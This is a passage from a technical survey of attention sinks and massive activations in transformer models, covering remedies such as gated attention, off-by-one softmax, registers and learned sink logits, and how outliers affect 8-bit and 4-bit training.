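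Much of this difference comes from the choice of models. Peng's group studied mainly Llama models. Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared Llama and Qwen models and found that the second feed-forward layer produces the massive values in Llama-2-7B, and the seventh does in Qwen3-8B. They also found two such layers in Qwen2.5-7B, so a single layer is common but not universal. When they replaced all the feed-forward layers with extra attention layers, activations still reached 637 but built up gradually.

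The accounts also differ in how much they attribute to normalization. Shi and colleagues treat its learned gains as a separate cause, whereas Shangwen Sun and colleagues merge them with the matrix that follows. Merging them doesn't change the output, so the disagreement is mostly about how to describe the same computation.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a simpler trigger in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, where a single coordinate in the input to the feed-forward layer determines whether a token develops massive activations. This is consistent with the formula λ(s·x)² if the direction s lies mostly along that coordinate.

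The position-zero circuit does not explain every sink either. Peng and colleagues tested models without the special marker that normally starts each text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of heads with a sink fell only from 94% to 89%, and it hardly changed beyond the first two layers. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 87% to 2%, and the loss on the remaining text improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Mistral's sink therefore depends on the marker itself rather than on the first position. Peng's group attributes this to training with a sliding window, in which later tokens cannot attend to the start of the text.

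Researchers also disagree about a more practical question, whether sinks are good for a model. Shi and colleagues try to weaken sinks without removing them by masking some coordinates in the input to the attention layers, which makes the first token's vector less uniform. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this raised the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 53.8 to 54.3.

Peng and colleagues instead try to make sinks form sooner. One method removes the loss term at the opening marker, so the model does not have to predict anything there. The other reserves some coordinates of the residual stream for the first token and the rest for all other tokens. Both methods produced better models than standard training, and Peng and colleagues conclude that early sinks are beneficial.

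Methods that strengthen sinks performed only about as well as gated attention, which adds a learned gate to each head's output and removes most sinks. The benefit therefore probably comes from making it easy for a head to contribute almost nothing.

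## Changing attention so that heads can do nothing, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, designers tried two ways to let an attention head do nothing. One adds a harmless place for an idle head's surplus attention, and the other changes the attention formula so that the head can output almost nothing. Many open models now include one of these changes. The earliest came from the Qualcomm team that in 2021 had traced BERT's rounding errors to outliers.

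### Clipped softmax and an early gate

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort wanted models that they could convert to 8-bit integers without special treatment. They looked for outliers, activations more than six standard deviations from the mean, in two late layers of BERT and found over 97% of them at separators, periods and commas. Attention maps showed that the head corresponding to the coordinate with the worst outliers gave nearly all its attention to the same tokens. The value vectors of these tokens were short, as in earlier studies of BERT. In an image model, background patches played the same role.

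The team had suggested in 2021 that outliers help heads perform a no-op, and now explained how trying to perform one produces outliers. Softmax can bring a weight close to zero but not to exactly zero. In a text of 128 tokens, leaving only 0.1% of the weight on the 127 tokens other than the sink takes a logit gap of about 11.8, and each further tenfold reduction takes another 2.3. LayerNorm shrinks large values, so the feed-forward layer before it has to output a very large value to produce such a gap. Because no weight reaches zero, the gradient keeps widening the gap, and the outliers grow for as long as training continues.

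The team's first remedy, clipped softmax, stretches each attention weight a slightly and cuts off anything outside the range from 0 to 1:

a′ = clip((ζ − γ)·a + γ, 0, 1)

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.485, and any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. No gradient flows through a clipped weight, so training stops pushing the logits to grow. In BERT, this setting cut the largest activation from 735 to about 20. A setting that allowed exact ones but not exact zeros left it at 741, as the explanation predicts.

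The second remedy, gated attention, multiplies the head's output by a learned gate:

output = sigmoid(G(x)) · Σ aⱼvⱼ

Each head has its own G, a small linear function of the current token's vector x. When the gate is close to zero, the head contributes almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to. The gates added less than 0.009% to BERT's size.

The table gives perplexity for the two language models and accuracy for the image model.

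| Model | Attention | Full precision | Largest activation | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 109 million parameters | Standard | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT, 125 million | Standard | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |
| Vision transformer, 22 million | Standard | 80.75% | 359 | 69.24% |
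| | Clipped softmax | 80.89% | 73.7 | 79.77% |
| | Gated | 81.01% | 79.8 | 79.82% |

Clipped softmax failed on OPT, where kurtosis rose from 1,778 to 19,728 even though the largest activation fell. Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain this. Gating helped all three models but did not fully solve the problem in a larger OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters. It lowered that model's 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, still far above the full-precision value of 12.2. The researchers were cautious about the small improvements at full precision because these did not appear at every setting.

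### Adding one to the denominator

Evan Miller proposed a simpler change in a 2023 blog post, *Attention Is Off By One*. It adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(zⱼ))

Since exp(0) = 1, this is the same as adding an imaginary token with a logit of 0 and a value vector of zeros. The head can assign surplus attention to this token. Miller called the result "quiet attention". The table shows the effect on a head with three tokens.

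| Logits | Ordinary weights | Off-by-one weights | Sum of off-by-one weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | 0.980, 0.007, 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 each | 0.25 each | 0.75 |
| −5, −5, −5 | 0.333 each | 0.007 each | 0.02 |
| −10, −10, −10 | 0.333 each | 0.00005 each | 0.0001 |

A head behaves almost as before when it finds a relevant token, but it can now output almost nothing when no token is relevant, by lowering all its logits. This is harder in long texts. With 1,000 tokens at a logit of −5, the weights still sum to 0.87, and the logits have to drop to about −12 before the sum falls below 0.01.

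Miller published the idea without experiments. This is the modified softmax that Kaul and colleagues later combined with OrthoAdam.

### Registers for image models

The next remedy came from a problem with attention maps. DINOv2, an image model from Meta, did surprisingly badly with a method that finds objects from a model's internal features, although its predecessor DINO had done well. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced the problem to about 2% of the patches, whose output vectors were roughly ten times longer than the rest. These long vectors mostly came from patches of uniform background, and they appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes and only after a third of training.

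Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single patches to find out what the long vectors of outlier patches contained. The classifiers identified an ordinary patch's position 41.7% of the time and an outlier patch's position 22.8% of the time. Outlier patches were much better for recognizing the whole image. On a test of aircraft types, the classifiers reached 79.1% accuracy from one outlier patch and 17.1% from one ordinary patch. The team concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

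"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposed adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarding them at the end. A 2020 translation model had already used extra tokens. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, and the team used four. With registers, DINOv2's score on one object-finding test rose from 35.3 to 55.4, and its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. OpenCLIP, another image model, got slightly worse at finding objects.

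The Qualcomm team saw background patches as a place to put unwanted attention, while Darcet and colleagues saw them as working memory. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) is closer to the Qualcomm view. It reports that a single token can reproduce most of the effect of four trained registers, and suggests that registers may mainly serve to hold large activations. Registers have remained in use despite this disagreement, and *ViT-5* (2026) includes four by default.

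### Learned sink logits

A register takes up a position in the sequence. A learned sink logit needs only one extra number per head, and OpenAI used it in gpt-oss, its two open language models from August 2025. The formula is Miller's with exp(s) in place of 1:

aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(zⱼ))

Each head learns its own s, and s = 0 gives the off-by-one softmax. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the design to off-by-one attention and attention sinks, and says it lets a head "pay no attention to any tokens".

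Half of the attention layers in gpt-oss attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. The first token soon drops out of this window, so those layers cannot use it as a sink. Xiao and colleagues had the same problem when they shortened the cache. This limitation may explain why sink logits are popular in models with windowed attention. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a dramatic improvement from adding them to such a model, which then matched or beat one with full attention in every layer.

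Other teams had less success with sink logits. In *InfiX-V1* (2026), replacing three quarters of the full-attention layers with windowed ones made the model worse even with sink logits, and the developers had to give the windowed layers more key and value heads. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test in which the learned sink replaced the first token as the sink in some heads but not others. Perplexity did not consistently improve, so the team left the sink logits out.

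### Qwen's comparison of gates

The largest study of gates, *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), came from Alibaba's Qwen team. It compared more than 30 variants, using mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters and ordinary models with 1.7 billion. Many recent designs included gates, but nobody had separated the gate's effect from that of the other changes. The team set out to do this, rather than to remove attention sinks. Switch Heads, for example, uses a gate to choose among several experts inside an attention head. When the team reduced the number of experts to one, leaving the gate no choice to make, most of the improvement remained.

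They tried a gate in five places: after the queries, after the keys, after the values, after the weighted average of the values, and after the layer's final matrix. They also varied whether heads shared a gate, whether each head had one gate or one for every entry of its output, whether the gate multiplied or added, and which function it used. The best version was

Y′ = Y ⊙ sigmoid(XW)

Here Y is the head's output, X is the current token's normalized vector, W is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The table gives results for the mixture-of-experts model after 400 billion tokens. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

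| Change | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| 16 more query heads | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.5 | 53.3 |
| Gate on each entry of the head's output | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.8 | 55.3 |
| One gate per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| Gate on the values | 25 million | 5.820 | 59.2 | 54.0 |
| Gate on the keys | 25 million | 6.016 | 59.2 | 50.5 |
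| Gate after the final matrix | 100 million | 6.017 | 59.4 | 50.9 |

The best gate lowered the loss by about 0.045 nats. Using one gate per head, which is close to the Qualcomm design, gave most of that improvement while adding less than a hundredth as many parameters.

Gates also made training more stable. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, they nearly eliminated loss spikes. The team then trained deeper models of the same size at higher learning rates:

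| Training | Peak learning rate | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion tokens | 0.004 | 7.421 | 7.288 |
| 400 billion tokens | 0.008 | 9.195 | 7.325 |
| 1 trillion tokens, larger batches | 0.0053 | 7.363 | 7.101 |
| 1 trillion tokens, larger batches | 0.008 | diverged | 7.078 |

The gated models tolerated the higher rate, but it changed their perplexity very little. Most of the improvement came from the gate itself.

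Qiu and colleagues turned to attention sinks only after these comparisons, so their search was closer to a systematic trial of variants than to a diagnosis. They did know about the Qualcomm gate, however, and named *Quantizable Transformers* as the most closely related work. They had noticed that most gates were nearly closed, with an average value of 0.116, and guessed that closed gates might serve the same function as a sink. Their measurements supported this. With gating, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94.

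Qiu and colleagues give two reasons why the gate helps. The first is that it adds a nonlinear step between the matrix that produces the values and the layer's final matrix. Without that step, the two matrices amount to a single linear map of limited rank, so the gate makes the layer more expressive. This reason is unrelated to attention sinks, and it explains why a gate after the final matrix did not help. Applying RMSNorm to each head's output instead of a gate lowered perplexity to 5.847, about two thirds of the gate's improvement, even though RMSNorm does not let a head reduce its output to near zero.

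The second reason is that the gate's value can approach zero. When the team restricted the gates to values between 0.5 and 1, the first token kept 45.1% of the attention and perplexity was 5.900. The gate also has to depend on the token doing the attending. Gates on the values depend instead on the tokens being attended to. With these gates, the largest activations fell to 125 but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention, another case of a sink without massive activations.

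The gate's effect on stability is harder to explain. Qiu and colleagues suggested that smaller activations reduce rounding errors in bfloat16. But when they clipped the output of every layer to between −100 and 100 without a gate, training at a learning rate of 0.008 still failed, so large activations in the residual stream are not the whole cause of the instability.

Removing the sink made the models easier to adapt to longer texts. With the original context of 32,000 tokens, the gated and standard models scored almost the same on a long-context test. After the team extended the context to 128,000 tokens by changing the position encoding, the gated model scored 58.8 and the standard model scored 31.7.

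Alibaba used the gate in Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. Alibaba Cloud says the gate helps eliminate attention sinks and massive activations and keeps the model numerically stable.

### Gates and sink logits compared

*Step 3.5 Flash* describes a model with one gate per head and shows that such a gate is also a kind of sink. If Z = Σ exp(zⱼ) is the ordinary denominator and the gate is sigmoid(g), multiplying the head's output by the gate has the same effect as adding a term to Z:

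| Method | Term added to Z | Sum of the attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0 | 1 |
| Off-by-one softmax | 1 | Z / (Z + 1) |
| Learned sink logit | exp(s) | Z / (Z + exp(s)) |
| One gate per head | Z · exp(−g) | sigmoid(g) |

With a sink logit, a head can bring its output close to zero only by making Z small, which means lowering the logits of every visible token. A gate avoids this, since g = −4 makes the weights effectively sum to 0.018 regardless of the text's length or the logits.

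### The case that outliers do useful work

If gates work by replacing something that outliers did, removing outliers without a replacement should harm the model. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), many of whom had worked on the 2025 gating paper, tested this idea in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. They argue that outliers let a model rescale its other activations through both softmax and RMSNorm. An attention sink takes weight away from the other tokens. An outlier dimension, which they call a "residual sink", raises a vector's RMS, so the normalization shrinks every other coordinate.

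Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, all equal to 1. Its RMS is 1, so RMSNorm leaves it unchanged. If one coordinate rises to 100, the RMS becomes 1.86 and RMSNorm shrinks the others to 0.54. The outlier becomes 54, but the learned gain can then nearly remove it. In one Qwen model, the gain for the outlier dimension was as low as 0.004, which would reduce 54 to about 0.2. The outlier changes the scale of everything else but contributes little itself, much as a sink token does in attention.

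The main experiments used models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens. The standard model had activations of up to 6,000 and a final loss of 1.964. Clipping the residual stream at 1,000 caused frequent loss spikes and raised the loss to 1.970, and clipping it at 100 made training diverge. With gated attention, training did not diverge even with clipping at 10, and the loss rose only from 1.957 to 1.960. The model evidently depended much less on its outliers with gates.

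Replacing RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, which treats each coordinate separately so that an outlier in one cannot rescale the others, also removed most outliers. Training diverged at the Qwen team's standard learning rate of 0.0043, and they had to lower it to 0.0005 before training converged, with a loss of 2.216. Shangwen Sun and colleagues had trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DynamicTanh without any loss of quality. The Qwen team's much higher standard learning rate may explain some of the difference. Outlier-driven rescaling may matter most when training is already close to its stability limit.

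The team added a small gate, called GatedNorm, after every normalization layer to replace this function of the outliers, in addition to using gated attention. GatedNorm reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24 billion parameters, it raised the average score on 11 tests from 52.7 to 54.8.

The same paper compares two open models that have one of the attention remedies, Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss, with Qwen3-235B, which has neither gates nor sink logits. In Qwen3-235B, two coordinates at the first token exceeded 1,000. The largest activation in Qwen3-Next was 38.5, and its sinks were weaker. In gpt-oss, the real tokens had no sinks or massive activations. Both Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss still had outlier dimensions. Changing attention therefore removes the extreme values at the sink token but not the milder ones that appear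 at nearly every token. Qiu and colleagues leave open why a model needs to rescale its activations.

### How a gate weakens a sink during training

In November 2026, Kim and colleagues connected the Qwen gate with the gradient explanation of massive activations, in which too much gradient flows back to the first token along its attention weights. A gate multiplies the gradient on its way back, just as it multiplied the output on the way forward:

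gradient at the value vector of s = Σ aₜₛ (Gₜ ⊙ gₜ)

Here Gₜ holds the gate values at token t, and gₜ is the gradient at the gated output. The gates can reduce the gradient that reaches the first token without any change to the attention map. If the attention weights on that token add up to 1,024 and every gate is 0.12, the token receives about as much gradient as it would from a total weight of 123 without gates.

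They trained two versions of a 410-million-parameter model, one with gates and one without, to check this. Without gates, the gradient at the first token's value vector was 25.4 times the average for the other tokens, and with gates it was 5.7 times. Adding gates also lowered the first token's average attention weight from 0.084 to 0.013 and the largest activation from 320 to 67. Training with gates could have produced these differences indirectly, so the team also recalculated the gradient in a trained gated model as if its gates were fully open, with everything else fixed. The gradient at the first token rose, so the gates were directly reducing it.

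The other half of the study concerns the forward pass. When many tokens attend to the same sink, their outputs share a pattern. Kim and colleagues measured such patterns with the eigenvalues of a table that compares every token's output with every other's. If the outputs were pure noise with a variance of 1, the eigenvalues would stay below about

(1 + √(T/D))²

for T tokens and D coordinates, which is 2.25 for 512 tokens and 2,048 coordinates. An eigenvalue above this limit, called a spike, indicates a shared pattern. In a gated 1-billion-parameter Qwen model, the strongest pattern before the gate often matched the attention to the sink, and the gate weakened it. Patterns closely aligned with the sink kept 74% of their strength, while weakly aligned ones kept 94.5%.

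That selectivity nearly disappeared when the team replaced each set of gates in a finished model with its average. However, Qiu and colleagues had found that models trained with one gate per head also lost most of their sink, with only 7.3% of attention on the first token, so the averaging result doesn't show that a single gate per head is too few. Kim and colleagues also proved that a weakened spike can become indistinguishable from noise, but only for a simplified gate that drops some tokens entirely and leaves the others unchanged.

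### Gates and sink logits in the open models of 2026

Models other than Qwen3-Next also use gates. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), Alibaba combined gated attention with Gated DeltaNet layers in its models from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text and needs no softmax. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with a separate gate for every entry of a head's output, as in Qwen's best version. Step 3.5 Flash has one gate per head. MiMo-V2-Flash and InfiX-V1 follow gpt-oss and use sink logits. The InfiX team also tried gates with extra query heads, but found no obvious advantage over adding key and value heads.

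The largest of these models is Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its model card lists 93 layers, of which 69 use linear attention and 24 use gated attention with compressed keys and values. The model also has a newer component, Attention Residuals, which lets each layer vary how much it takes from earlier layers. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that this component made sinks and outliers worse in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. That test started from a standard Llama model, so it does not show whether the gates in Kimi K3 offset the effect.

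## Outliers and training in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, 2022 to 2026

Bondarenko, Kaul, Park and their colleagues removed outliers so that finished models would still work after rounding to 8 or 4 bits. Training at this precision is harder because rounding errors also affect the gradients and can build up over trillions of tokens. In *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024) described an 8-bit run that appeared stable for about 200 billion tokens, then diverged because of outliers in one part of the model. The largest 8-bit and 4-bit runs since then have mostly left outliers in place and limited their effect with finer scaling.

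### Why fewer bits save money

Halving the number of bits in a value halves the memory it takes up and simplifies the circuits that multiply it. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the company's Blackwell chips multiply matrices twice as fast in 8 bits as in bfloat16, and four to six times as fast in 4 bits. A whole training run speeds up less because some steps stay in higher precision. Fishman and colleagues measured a 37% overall speed-up for 8-bit training on Intel chips.

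Lee, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *To FP8 and Back Again*, point out that cost is the only reason to train in fewer bits, so a faster method may not be worth using if it is less stable. A method that is 34% faster finishes the same run in about 75% of the time, but if a failure forces the team to repeat a third of the run, the total time is about the same as with the slower method.

Training can diverge even in bfloat16. Lee and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for 5% of its normal length with many random seeds, and 18 of 188 runs diverged in bfloat16, compared with none of 70 in a format with three more bits of precision. They also tested 8-bit software from *FP8-LM* (2023). It matched bfloat16 for a small Llama model trained on clean educational text, but for a GPT-2 model trained on rougher web text, it did not catch up even after six times as many steps. They suspect that data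 quality matters, although the two tests also used different models.

### Formats and scaling factors

*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) defined the two common 8-bit formats, whose names give the number of exponent bits (E) and fraction bits (M). The table also includes the usual 4-bit format.

| Format | Total bits | Largest value | Spacing between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5M2 | 8 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
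| E4M3 | 8 | 448 | 0.125 |
| E2M1 | 4 | 6 | 0.5 |

The usual advice was to use E4M3 for weights and activations, and E5M2 for gradients, which vary more in size. As with 8-bit integers, each group of values shares a scaling factor, which brings the group's largest value close to the format's maximum.

A floating-point format handles outliers much better than an 8-bit integer does. For the token in Qwen3-32B with a peak activation of 35,328, the scaling factor in E4M3 is 448/35,328. This scales the median magnitude of 12.4 to 0.157, which rounds to 0.156 and becomes 12.3 when the scaling is reversed. Only original magnitudes below about 0.08 round to zero.

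This works only if the scaling factor fits the current values. Finding their maximum takes an extra pass over the data, which can cancel out the speed gained from 8-bit arithmetic. Many systems therefore use delayed scaling, which bases the factor on maxima from earlier steps. If the recent maximum was 50, the factor is about 9. A sudden activation of 500 then becomes about 4,480, ten times the E4M3 limit of 448. If the software clips it to that limit, the model continues with 50 instead of 500.

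### An 8-bit run that failed after 200 billion tokens

*FP8-LM* had tested 8-bit training on up to 100 billion tokens. Fishman and colleagues, at Intel and the Technion in Israel, wanted to extend this to 2 trillion. They trained a model with the Llama-2-7B architecture on 256 Intel Gaudi2 chips, using E4M3 in the forward pass, E5M2 in the backward pass and delayed scaling. The loss followed that of a bfloat16 run until about 200 billion tokens and then rose sharply.

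To find the cause, they recorded the largest activation in each layer over several dozen consecutive steps. At the start of training, these maxima were steady. After 200 billion tokens, some layers had sudden, very large outliers at some steps and not at others, which is the pattern that delayed scaling handles worst. They traced the outliers to SwiGLU, the gated unit in the feed-forward layers of most current language models. For an input vector x and two learned weight vectors w₁ and w₂, each unit computes

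output = (w₁·x)(w₂·x) σ(w₂·x)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which is close to 1 when w₂·x is large. If w₁ and w₂ point in unrelated directions, an input that makes one product large usually leaves the other small. If they point the same way, both products grow together. An input for which both equal 10 gives an output of 100, and doubling that input gives 400.

In a channel that produced outliers, w₁ and w₂ were almost uncorrelated early in training. Between 125 and 210 billion tokens, their correlation rose steeply and both vectors became longer, just as the 8-bit loss began to worsen. In another channel the two vectors came to point in opposite directions, which produces large negative outputs.

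Fishman and colleagues also offered a proof that such alignment is the natural end point of training. When w₂·x is large enough for σ to stay almost constant, the gradient for w₁ depends on w₂ in the same way as the gradient for w₂ depends on w₁. With an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights, training can come to rest only where

w₁ = Aw₂ and w₂ = Aw₁

for the same symmetric matrix A. From this they conclude that w₁ equals w₂ or −w₂. The equations alone do not guarantee it, however. If A flips the sign of the second coordinate, then w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (1, −1) satisfy both equations and are perpendicular. The proof also describes a model that has finished learning, whereas the failure came partway through the run. The measured correlations are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Shangwen Sun and colleagues add independent support, because in the original Llama-2-7B they found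 nearly parallel weight vectors in the feed-forward units that write massive activations.

Fishman and colleagues kept the SwiGLU output in bfloat16 and everything else in 8 bits, and the model trained on 2 trillion tokens without diverging. This confirmed that the SwiGLU output caused the divergence and ruled out normalization and attention. Their permanent fix, Smooth-SwiGLU, gives each channel i its own factor sᵢ, based on that channel's current maximum. It multiplies the channel by sᵢ before rounding and divides by sᵢ after the next matrix, so apart from rounding the model computes the same function. After training, the factors can be merged into the weights, so they add no computation.

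| Training method | Speed compared with bfloat16 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit | +37% | Diverged |
| 8-bit, SwiGLU output in bfloat16 | +27% | Stable |
| 8-bit with Smooth-SwiGLU | +34% | Stable |

The first version of the paper showed the Smooth-SwiGLU run only to about 300 billion tokens, not far past the point of failure. The version published in 2025 shows the run to about 1.8 trillion tokens, with test scores similar to those from bfloat16 training.

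The same run stored both of Adam's running averages in 8 bits. In trials with a 100-million-parameter model, the only combination of formats that matched the baseline was E4M3 for the average of gradients and E5M2 for the average of squared gradients. The second average needs E5M2's wider range because Adam divides by its square root, so its smallest values have the largest effect on the update. Together with 16-bit master weights, the 8-bit averages reduced memory use from 63 to 44 gigabytes per chip.

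This failure is the clearest low-precision example of how inspecting activations can locate a fault, but the fix did not require the full explanation. Smooth-SwiGLU scales the outliers better without removing them or changing the alignment of the weights. An engineer who switched one set of values at a time back to bfloat16 would have found a stable recipe without knowing about the alignment, though that recipe would have lost a few percentage points of speed. The diagnosis mainly showed where up-to-date scaling was worth the overhead and why shorter trials had missed the problem.

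### DeepSeek-V3 and finer scaling

Three months after the first version of the Intel paper, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a much larger model trained mostly in 8 bits. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no open-source large model had used 8-bit training before.

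DeepSeek's engineers cited Fishman and colleagues on the problem of outliers and adopted a remedy that works wherever an outlier appears. Every 128 neighbouring activations of a token share a scaling factor, as do the weights in each 128 × 128 block. In a token vector with 4,096 entries, an outlier therefore affects the rounding of only 127 other values. The software computes each factor from the current values, so a sudden outlier cannot overflow. The small groups also let the engineers use the more precise E4M3 format for gradients.

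A second problem, largely unrelated to outliers, was that the H800 chips DeepSeek used kept only about 14 bits of the running total when adding up the products in an 8-bit matrix multiplication. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused a maximum error of nearly 2%. DeepSeek's code therefore adds the partial sum to a 32-bit total after every 128 products. DeepSeek also kept the embedding layer, output layer, routers, normalization and attention in higher precision.

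The team compared this recipe with bfloat16 on two trial models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on roughly a trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the bfloat16 loss, which the team considered within normal random variation. The full run had no irrecoverable loss spikes, and the team never had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

Group size did matter. When DeepSeek's engineers also used 128 × 128 blocks for the gradients of the activations, a 16-billion-parameter model diverged in a run of about 300 billion tokens. Such a block covers 128 tokens, so one token with a very large gradient sets the scale for the other 127. The engineers suspected this kind of imbalance but did not report which tokens were responsible. In 2026, Chen, Lin and Yao measured gradient sinks at the first token, which would fit that suspicion.

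DeepSeek-V3 also contains SwiGLU units, and it was trained on about 70 times as many tokens as the Intel model had been when it failed. Better scaling would therefore probably have prevented the Intel failure even if nobody had diagnosed its cause, although the two models differ in too many ways to be certain. Lee and colleagues argue from DeepSeek's recipe that if the earlier 8-bit methods had been stable enough to save money, DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own matrix multiplication code.

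### NVIDIA's 4-bit recipe

E2M1 can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so the groups that share a scaling factor have to be smaller still. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses groups of 32 and allows only powers of two as scaling factors. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses groups of 16, stores each group's factor in E4M3 and adds a 32-bit factor for the whole matrix.

Suppose the largest value in a group is 7. MXFP4 has to divide it by 2 to fit it in range. The result, 3.5, rounds to 3 or 4, so the restored value is 6 or 8. NVFP4 can divide by 1.125 instead, which gives a restored value of 6.75. In a comparison of models with 8 billion parameters, the final loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with bfloat16, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more training data to match NVFP4's loss.

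*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* combines the format with four techniques:

- **Selected layers in higher precision.** Training diverged when every linear layer used 4 bits, and tests traced the failure to the last few layers. NVIDIA kept 16% of the linear layers in bfloat16, most of them at the end of the model.
- **Hadamard transforms.** These are rotations that spread an outlier across its group. A group with one value of 60 and 15 zeros turns into 16 values of 15 or −15. As in Anthropic's experiments, the rotation cancels out when it applies to both sides of a matrix multiplication. Random sign flips guard against the reverse case, in which 16 equal values would combine into one outlier.
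- **Square blocks for weights.** The backward pass reads the weight matrix in the other direction, so groups along a row would give it differently rounded weights from those in the forward pass. Blocks of 16 × 16 look the same from both directions.
- **Stochastic rounding of gradients.** Ordinary rounding turns a scaled gradient of 0.1 into 0 every time. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 one time in five, so the average is right.

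In the main test, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in 4-bit arithmetic and compared it with an 8-bit baseline rather than a bfloat16 one. The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the baseline's for most of training, but the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% as the learning rate fell towards the end, or about 0.02 nats for a model with a loss of 1.5 nats. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model scored nearly three points lower on coding, a difference NVIDIA suspects is partly noise. Switching to bfloat16 for the last phase of training reduced the gap in loss.

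NVIDIA found this recipe mainly through ablations, which remove one component at a time and compare the loss. The Hadamard transforms depend on knowing that outliers exist and that a rotation can spread them, but NVIDIA took this from research on compressing trained models and did not have to find out where the outliers came from. The feed-forward layers in the 12-billion-parameter model use squared ReLU, which squares positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero. Their outputs therefore grow quadratically from the start of training, whereas SwiGLU's do so only once its weights align. Evidently, even 4-bit training can handle quadratic growth if the scaling is fine enough.

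### Preventing outliers instead

McClendon and colleagues call massive activations the main obstacle to training in low precision. NVIDIA's result suggests they are a smaller obstacle, since the company trained its model with Adam and did nothing to prevent outliers.

Other researchers have tried to prevent outliers by changing the model's design. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) notes that gated units in general and pre-norm placement both amplify outliers, so replacing SwiGLU alone may not be enough. It describes the Outlier Protected block from He and colleagues as promising but not yet tested in 8-bit pre-training. *µnit Scaling* describes an 8-bit method that needs no scaling factors computed during training. Park and colleagues trained a model almost free of outliers, but rounded it to 4 bits only after training. DeepSeek itself moved partly towards prevention in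 DeepSeek-V4, which clamps activations.

### The 4-bit models of 2026

NVIDIA has since used its recipe for much larger models that combine attention, Mamba layers and mixtures of experts. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a loss gap of less than 1% between 4-bit and bfloat16 training on Nano, the smallest model in the family. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 25 trillion tokens. That model and its larger successor use the same combination of small groups, rotations and protected layers to tolerate outliers.

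During the training of Nemotron 3 Super, the number of weight gradients equal to exactly zero kept growing, reaching 7% of all parameters by the end. The engineers found that channels in some experts had shrunk almost to nothing. They then trained Nano on a trillion tokens in both bfloat16 and a 4-bit format, and the 4-bit version had about three times as many zero gradients. Switching a 4-bit run back to bfloat16 returned the count to normal. The engineers concluded that 4-bit rounding was turning gradients that were already tiny into zeros. Training remained stable, so the diagnosis mainly reassured them. Earlier, they had found that many values in the Mamba output layers of smaller models rounded to zero in 4 bits, and they had changed the design to use an 8-bit format for those layers.

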